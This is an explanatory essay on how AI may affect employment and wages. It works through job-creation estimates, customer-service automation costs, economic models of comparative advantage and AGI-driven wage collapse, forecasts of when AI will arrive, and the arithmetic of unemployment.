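There is no official count of the jobs AI has created. In one of the few attempts to count them, the professional network LinkedIn estimated in January 2026 that AI had added about 1.3 million jobs worldwide in roles such as AI engineer and data annotator (a person who labels examples for training models), and another 600,000 or more in data centres.

Those figures are large compared with the fall of roughly 800,000 in call-centre workers since 2023, but they don't show the net effect on jobs. They come from online profiles and job advertisements. An engineer who would otherwise have written different software counts as an added job, and an annotator who works a few hours a week may count as one too. The call-centre figure is also an imperfect measure of the jobs lost to AI, because AI caused only part of that fall and may be removing jobs elsewhere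 too.

Most of the jobs a data centre creates are temporary construction jobs. The US Chamber of Commerce estimated in 2017 that a typical large data centre employed nearly 1,700 local workers during construction and about 157 once it was running. The buildings have become much larger since then, but most of the work is still in construction. Electricians and builders benefit as long as companies keep building more data centres every year. Those jobs would disappear if construction slowed, even if every data centre stayed open.

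Within customer service, the new work includes updating documents, testing AI agents and reviewing their conversations. The staffing example assumed 20 such specialists for 213 lost posts. Forrester's model has a higher ratio, with about 215 people in new roles after a large contact centre loses 800 representatives, or roughly one for every four.

A company's savings can also create jobs elsewhere, and the staffing example shows roughly how many. Automation saved $13.7 million a year on 213 American posts. The table shows where that money goes next. The figures for the AI company rest on the generous assumption that it spends everything it receives on staff, at $250,000 each, although much of its revenue really goes on computing. Where customers or owners receive the money, 60% of what they spend is assumed to pay for labour, at $64,200 per job, the former cost of a representative.

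| Where the $13.7 million goes | $ million | Jobs it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | 5.0 | 20 |
| Specialists at the company | 2.0 | 20 |
| Customers, as refunds for extra errors | 2.0 | 19 |
| Lower prices or higher profits | 4.7 | 44 |
| Total | 13.7 | 103 |

All the money is still spent, but it pays for about half as many jobs as before, because more of it goes to highly paid people and to the owners of machines and buildings. Those who receive it will spend it again, as the representatives did with their wages, so later rounds of spending don't change the comparison much. The savings would pay for more jobs if they went mostly to restaurants or home care, where wages are low and most of the cost is labour.

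Economists who expect no lasting shortage of jobs would accept this arithmetic but say that it leaves out what happens next. When too many people are looking for work, central banks tend to cut interest rates, which encourages spending, and some employers find it profitable to hire at lower wages. Over time, the total number of jobs has followed the number of people who want one far more closely than it has followed technology. This is a strong argument about the number of jobs after past waves of automation, but a weaker one about pay or how long a 50-year-old representative will have to look for work.

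### The World Economic Forum's 170 million jobs

The most quoted global figures come from the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting of business and political leaders. Its *Future of Jobs Report 2025* predicts that 170 million jobs will appear and 92 million will disappear between 2025 and 2030, a net gain of 78 million. Optimists often cite this as a forecast of AI's effect on jobs.

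The Forum's forecast covers much more than the effects of technology. The Forum asked more than 1,000 large employers how they expected various occupations in their organisations to grow or shrink, and applied the answers to about 1.2 billion formal jobs around the world. The employers also took into account the shift to clean energy, ageing populations, the cost of living and trade disputes. The most new jobs are expected to be for farmworkers, followed by others such as delivery drivers and builders, and few of these jobs have much to do with chatbots.

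For AI and information processing, the report gives 11 million jobs created and 9 million displaced. The net gain of 2 million is under 0.2% of the jobs covered, far too small for a survey of this kind to distinguish from zero. Large employers can reasonably estimate their own hiring, but they don't know which companies will start up or fail, and they answered in 2024, before most of them had seen an AI agent at work. The figures are a fair record of what managers expected then, but they aren't evidence that AI creates nearly two jobs for each one it removes.

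### A forecast of small gains

In 2024, Acemoglu used the task model for a forecast of his own, which became the standard reference for people who thought the excitement about AI was overdone. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* estimates that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. The calculation is short:

- AI could affect about 20% of the tasks in the US economy, weighted by their value.
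- Companies could profitably use it within ten years for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks.
- It would cut the labour cost of these tasks by 27%, which is about 14.4% of their total cost.
- The gain is therefore 4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%.

Acemoglu lowered this estimated gain to about 0.53% because he expected later uses of AI to involve harder tasks than the early experiments did. In his model, such a small gain would also be bad for workers, because it would create little new spending to offset any work AI displaces.

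The 27% in the calculation now looks too low. It is the average of two early experiments, and one of them is the first version of the customer-service study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found a 14% gain with an assistant that ran on a model from 2020. T-Tech's software has since cut the time that representatives spend on each customer by 39%, and an AI agent that resolves a contact for $0.99 instead of $3.42 saves 71%. The 23% share also looks too low. It came from research on computer vision, where companies often had to pay for a custom system for each task, while a general language model can take on many tasks at little extra cost.

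Acemoglu's estimate of the gain from AI would be four times as large, about 2.6%, if companies could use AI profitably for twice as many tasks and saved twice as much on each. His estimate leaves out scientific discoveries and new products, which his method can't capture and which could matter more than cheaper office work.

His caution about the speed of adoption has held up better than his figures for what AI can do. Only a quarter of American businesses use AI, and the share of companies that report any effect on their profits has stopped rising. His ten-year forecast runs until about 2034 and could still turn out nearly right if firms keep adopting AI this slowly, although the technology he based it on is long out of date.

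## Whether people keep paid work if AI can do most tasks

Rising demand and new tasks make up for lost jobs only if people do some of the added work. If AI can learn new tasks as readily as old ones, displaced workers may find no equivalent of the typing jobs that were open to the generation after the telephone operators. Economists often reply that people would still have work because of comparative advantage.

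### Comparative advantage

The English economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that a country can gain from trade even if it is worse than its trading partner at producing everything. It should specialise in whatever it is least bad at, because the partner has better uses for its own time. The same reasoning applies to AI as long as there isn't enough computing power to do everything at once.

Suppose an hour of computing can either handle 12 contacts or earn $50 at other work, such as designing drugs. A person handles six contacts an hour, equally well. Those six contacts would take half an hour of computing, which could earn $25 elsewhere, so a company gains by hiring the person at any wage below $25 an hour. To handle 1,200 contacts, it could use 100 hours of computing and give up $5,000, or hire people for 200 hours at $20 an hour and pay them $4,000.

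The most it will pay per hour is

(h / m) × v

Here h is the number of contacts a person handles in an hour, m is the number that an hour of computing handles, and v is what an hour of computing earns in its best other use. If v falls from $50 to $5, the ceiling falls from $25 to $2.50. The theorem implies that some wage is always low enough for the company to hire the person, but in this case that wage is far below the American minimum wage and nobody could live on it.

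Better software can also lower the ceiling on pay. If an hour of computing handles 120 contacts and could still earn only $50 elsewhere, the ceiling is again $2.50. But if the software also becomes ten times as good at designing drugs, v rises to $500 and the ceiling returns to $25. People's pay therefore depends on whether AI improves faster at their work than at everything else.

The most an employer would pay for a person to handle simple contacts is already low. A representative can handle 15 four-minute contacts in an hour, and an AI agent costs $0.99 per contact, so an employer has no reason to pay more than about $15 for that hour. A productive hour costs more than that in the earlier staffing example, at $51 with an American representative and $16 with an offshore one.

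### Scarce computing and the cost of dealing with people

Optimists reply that computing will stay scarce, because a society with very capable AI would always have something more valuable for it to do than answer questions about parcels. Scarcity could easily support wages for some years, but it is a weaker basis for expecting them to hold up permanently, because people can build more computers. When a product earns unusually high returns and companies can make more of it, they usually do so until the returns fall. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports economist Charles Jones's estimate that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s.

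A more serious objection is that AI systems might stop dealing with people. Ricardo's argument leaves out the work of explaining a task to a person, waiting for the result and checking it. In the example, an hour of a person's work frees 30 minutes of computing. If checking that work takes 15 minutes of computing, the wage ceiling falls from $25 to $12.50. If checking takes 30 minutes, the person isn't worth hiring even unpaid. Farm horses also had a comparative advantage in some tasks, but once tractors were cheap, few farmers found those tasks worth the cost of feed and stabling.

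Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, show how this can happen inside a company. They describe production as a series of steps and let AI carry out several neighbouring steps as one chain. A person may have the comparative advantage in a middle step, but giving that step to a person would break the chain, so the company gives it to the AI too. In a refund, for example, a representative might be relatively good at judging whether an exception applies. But if the AI agent does everything before and after, the benefit of her judgement could be too small to justify stopping for it.

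Many companies do stop for it now, because representatives are still better than AI at difficult contacts. The objection applies to AI that is about as good as a person at every step.

### What happens to wages when machines can do everything

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do every task people can, or at least every mental task. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh model how wages change as AI approaches AGI. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines become able to do tasks that need more computing over time. Production requires a mix of tasks, so people's work becomes more valuable when machines increase the output of the other tasks.

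Two forces then compete. Automation pushes people into the shrinking set of tasks that machines can't do, which lowers wages. Investment in more machines makes the people doing those remaining tasks scarcer by comparison, which raises wages. People stay scarce as long as the share of tasks that only they can do is larger than

L / (K + L)

Here L is the amount of labour and K is the amount of capital, such as computers and robots, measured by how much work each can do. If there is ten times as much capital as labour, people need to keep more than 1/11, or about 9%, of all tasks. Below that level, some people have to do tasks that machines can also do, and everyone's wage falls to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

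| Scenario | What machines learn to do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

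If wages collapse, they fall to about 36% of their initial level under the starting values Korinek and Suh chose, while output grows by as much as 18% a year. Everyone in the model still works because wages fall as far as needed to keep them employed, which real wages seldom do.

The outcome depends crucially on whether there is a hardest human task. Korinek and Suh suggest there may be, because the brain's computing capacity is finite. If so, machines will eventually be able to do it, and wages will collapse however much people save and invest. If tasks can get harder without limit, wages can rise forever, but only if machines don't automate the remaining tasks too quickly. In the simulated economy, wages grow fastest when automation reduces the remaining tasks by 9% a year, and they collapse if the rate exceeds 18%. The true thresholds could be very different, since no real economy can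 accumulate capital as fast as the simulated one.

Adding a resource that nobody can produce more of, such as land or minerals, to the model makes the outlook worse. If that resource receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and labor stops being scarce after about 25 years. Automating research improves the outlook, because faster discovery makes every hour of work more productive.

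### Higher total wages and a vanishing share

Pascual Restrepo, who developed the task model with Acemoglu, reaches a more cheerful-sounding conclusion in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that AI will be able to do all work with a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power will grow without limit. He divides work into bottlenecks, such as producing food and energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which doesn't have to. He lists customer support as a possible example of supplementary work.

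AI ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Ricardo's argument suggests that AI and people should each specialise, but Restrepo replies that this would leave the economy lopsided. If people alone did one kind of bottleneck work, its supply would stay fixed while everything else grew, so it would soon be worth using some computing power on it. AI then does the work people sell as well as its own, just as a very large country trading with a small one produces both goods, and AI's costs set the price of everything people sell.

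In Restrepo's scenario, people may keep some supplementary work indefinitely, but their pay can't exceed the cost of having AI do it, because otherwise somebody would automate the work. Representatives could therefore keep their jobs because their wages had fallen too low to make replacing them worthwhile.

The share of income that goes to workers shrinks towards zero. If H is the computing needed to reproduce everything that people can do, and Q is the total computing available, their share is at most H / (Q + H). Workers can receive up to half of all income when Q equals H, but no more than 1% when Q is 99 times H, even if their wages haven't fallen.

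Restrepo also proves that total wages end up at least as high as before computers could do any of the work. He reasons that a representative group of workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so if the efficient choice is for them to stay, their work must be worth at least that much where they are. The proof assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. Otherwise, people in the zone would have to compete with AI companies for land and energy.

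This conflicts less with Korinek and Suh's collapse than it seems to. Restrepo starts from an economy with no computing, and in Korinek and Suh's model, wages after a collapse equal what they would be with no automation. Neither result rules out a large fall from today's wages, which a great deal of automation has already raised. Restrepo's guarantee also applies to the total, so one occupation can lose heavily while another gains. Restrepo discloses that he has advised Anthropic on economics since May 2025.

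### Weak links

Jones expects the economic effects to arrive much more slowly, because production is limited by its weakest links. For example, an AI agent can approve a replacement refrigerator in seconds, but the customer still has to wait for a van to deliver it.

With Christopher Tonetti, he estimates how much this matters in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, while everything else stays the same. Output is then multiplied by

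(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for a shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti use a low value, 0.3, and assume that mental work accounts for a third of the economy. Even unlimited free mental work would then raise output by only about 19% (1.5^0.43 ≈ 1.19). With σ at 0.5, output would rise by 50%, and with σ at 0.75 it would more than triple. The 19% figure therefore depends heavily on σ, which economists can estimate only roughly, and only from past technologies.

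What happens to workers depends on whether machines learn to do the last few tasks. If people always have to do some essential tasks, those tasks become so valuable compared with everything machines make that labour's share of income rises towards 100%, whereas it falls to zero if machines learn every task. Jones and Tonetti project that if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, these two futures will look almost the same for the next 75 years. A healthy labour market in 2026 is therefore poor evidence about which one is coming.

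Jones and Tonetti also simulate a faster path, in which the whole economy automates at the speed of the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because the author expects automation sooner than Jones does. Jones and Tonetti's dates deserve less confidence than their reasoning, because they call their numbers preliminary and measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when.

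Weak links don't automatically help the people who lose other work. A task that only people can do pays well if few people can do it, but if millions of former office workers can do it too, competition will hold down the pay.

### Jobs whose tasks depend on one another

A single job can also have weak links. In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Gans and Goldfarb study work in which the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

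Suppose an insurance claims handler spends two hours each on investigating a claim, deciding it and writing to the customer. If the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and the value of the work is the three qualities multiplied together, her work is worth 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Software then takes over the writing and matches the quality she reached in two hours. She can now spend three hours on each of the other tasks, which raises the value to 2 × 3 × 3 = 18. If the software also takes over investigating at the same quality, she can spend all six hours on the decision. The work is then worth 2 × 2 × 6 = 24, three times its original value, with two of her three tasks automated.

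If the software also makes the decision, again at the quality of two hours' work, the result is worth only 8. The employer has good reason to keep her until the software can decide claims about as well as she does with six hours to think, or costs so little that the lower quality is acceptable. Her income may rise for years as software improves and then fall suddenly. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores, which treat tasks as separate and add them up, overstate displacement in jobs like this.

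Customer service only partly fits the model. When a representative handles a disputed bill, the investigation, decision and explanation depend on one another, so an AI assistant that saves time on one can improve the rest. But a badly handled password reset doesn't affect another customer's billing dispute, so an employer can hand all the resets to an AI agent and cut staff. The claims handler keeps her job because her employer can't separate the easy parts of her work from the hard ones as cleanly.

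### Work that might stay with people

Even if AI could do everything, customers might want some work done by people because they are people. Someone may enjoy a concert less if a machine plays it. Restrepo doubts that this preference would always hold. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired, and asks whether people would still insist on a human. He may be right about many patients, but he assumes that enough computing can make up for the therapist not being human, and people who want a human may not accept that.

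Customers' preference for people keeps representatives employed only if somebody pays for it. In the staffing example, an eight-minute contact costs $6.85 with an American representative and $0.99 with an AI agent that can resolve it. A company that uses people for 1,000 such contacts therefore spends an extra $5,860. If keeping a customer is worth $100 in profit, the human service pays for itself only if it stops at least 59 of those 1,000 customers from leaving. A private bank with rich clients might easily reach that number, but an online shoe shop probably wouldn't. Surveys in which customers say they prefer people don't settle this, because they seldom cover how much more those customers would pay.

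Legal responsibility keeps some people in work, but not necessarily many. Judges may have to be human as long as voters want human judges. In customer service, courts generally hold the company responsible, and it can meet that responsibility with a few employees who set rules and review unusual cases. Spain's right to a human representative protects more jobs, but only as many as are needed to handle the customers who ask for one.

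People will probably keep paid physical work for longer. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks likely to need people for at least several decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building. Customer service representatives do almost no physical work, so this would help them only if they changed jobs. Some could retrain as electricians or carers, but the more office workers who did so at once, the harder it would be for each to find well-paid work.

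Governments can also reserve tasks for people. Korinek and Suh call work that people keep after machines could do it "nostalgic jobs", and their formula implies that an economy with plenty of capital would need few of them. With 99 times as much capital as labour, reserving a little over 1% of tasks would be enough to keep labour scarce. However, these would have to be tasks that buyers can't easily do without. A law that reserved telephone support for people would achieve little if customers used an app instead.

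Slowing automation more generally can also keep wages rising, but the lost output grows over time. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, the economy eventually loses almost everything it could have produced. A government might prefer to let automation continue and share the proceeds. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource and distributing its returns. Either could leave a former representative better off than her old wage did, but neither would give her paid work.

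Ownership of the machines therefore matters as much as employment. In Korinek and Suh's model, a single household owns all the capital, so the household grows richer even while its wages collapse. A customer service representative who earns $44,770 a year and has few savings would lose the wages without gaining the wealth.

### How soon AI might match experts

Some forecasters expect AI this capable very soon. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI overtakes the best human AI researchers during 2027 and is better than experts at virtually every mental task by the end of that year. Some of the scenario's authors thought at the time that this would take longer.

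Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, for years put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at about 50%. He defines minimal AGI as AI that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do, which is a lower standard than beating experts.

Others have expected a much longer wait. In *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025), Ege Erdil, a co-founder of a company that aims to automate all work, told Patel that he expected AI to be able to do everything a remote worker does around 2045. He argued that people underestimate how many different skills an ordinary job requires. Travel agents, for instance, spend only a small part of their time booking flights. His point about skills still holds, but 2045 looks much less plausible given the rapid progress METR has measured since.

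*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive, so agreeing on a date wouldn't end the dispute about jobs. AI that can do a task also may not do it cheaply at every company. If the "AI 2027" scenario is roughly right, the technology could be ready in 2027 while most businesses are still deciding how to use it.

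### When jobs disappear faster than new ones appear

Even if AI eventually adds more jobs than it removes, people can go through years of unemployment first. Suppose a country has 1,000 workers, 960 of them employed. AI removes 200 jobs and leads employers to create 220 others, 22 a year for ten years. The losses are also spread over ten years in the slow case, but over only two in the fast case.

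| End of year | People employed, slow loss | People employed, fast loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 960 | 960 |
| 1 | 962 | 882 |
| 2 | 964 | 804 |
| 5 | 970 | 870 |
| 10 | 980 | 980 |

Both cases end with 20 more people in work. But in the fast case, unemployment reaches almost 20% after two years, and employment doesn't return to its old level until the tenth year.

Unemployment depends on how quickly people lose jobs and how quickly those without work find them. If a share s of employed people lose their jobs each month and a share f of unemployed people find one, unemployment settles at

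s / (s + f)

With s at 1% and f at 24%, this gives an unemployment rate of 4%, the US rate in November. If AI doubled the rate of job loss to 2%, unemployment would settle at 7.7%. If cautious hiring also halved an unemployed person's monthly chance of finding work to 12%, unemployment would reach 14.3%. Halving the chance of finding work would by itself raise unemployment to 7.7%, so widespread hiring freezes can raise unemployment as much as a doubling of job losses, even though current staff keep their jobs.

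The effect of displacing 15 million American workers, as Briggs estimates, depends heavily on how long it takes. Over two years instead of ten, the monthly number would rise from 125,000 to 625,000, more than a third of the 1.7 million people employers now lay off or discharge in a month. Employers also hire 5.1 million people a month, but that figure may overstate how many displaced workers they could absorb, because many of those hires fill jobs that someone else has just left.

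Past adjustments have sometimes taken a generation or more. In Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*, the economist Michael Strain points to the Industrial Revolution, when real wages stagnated for decades. People who were adults when that stagnation began may have seen little of the prosperity that followed.

In Restrepo's model, if the supply of computing limits automation, companies automate tasks gradually as they acquire more of it, total wages keep rising, and workers have time to move to other work. If computing is plentiful and software is the limit, each breakthrough can automate a whole set of tasks at once, and the pay of the people who did them can drop suddenly. Customer service has so far been closer to the gradual case, but mostly because connecting AI agents to each company's systems takes time, and companies do most of that work only once. After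 thousands of companies have finished it, a better AI model could reach all their agents within weeks, and the representatives they no longer needed would be looking for work at the same time.
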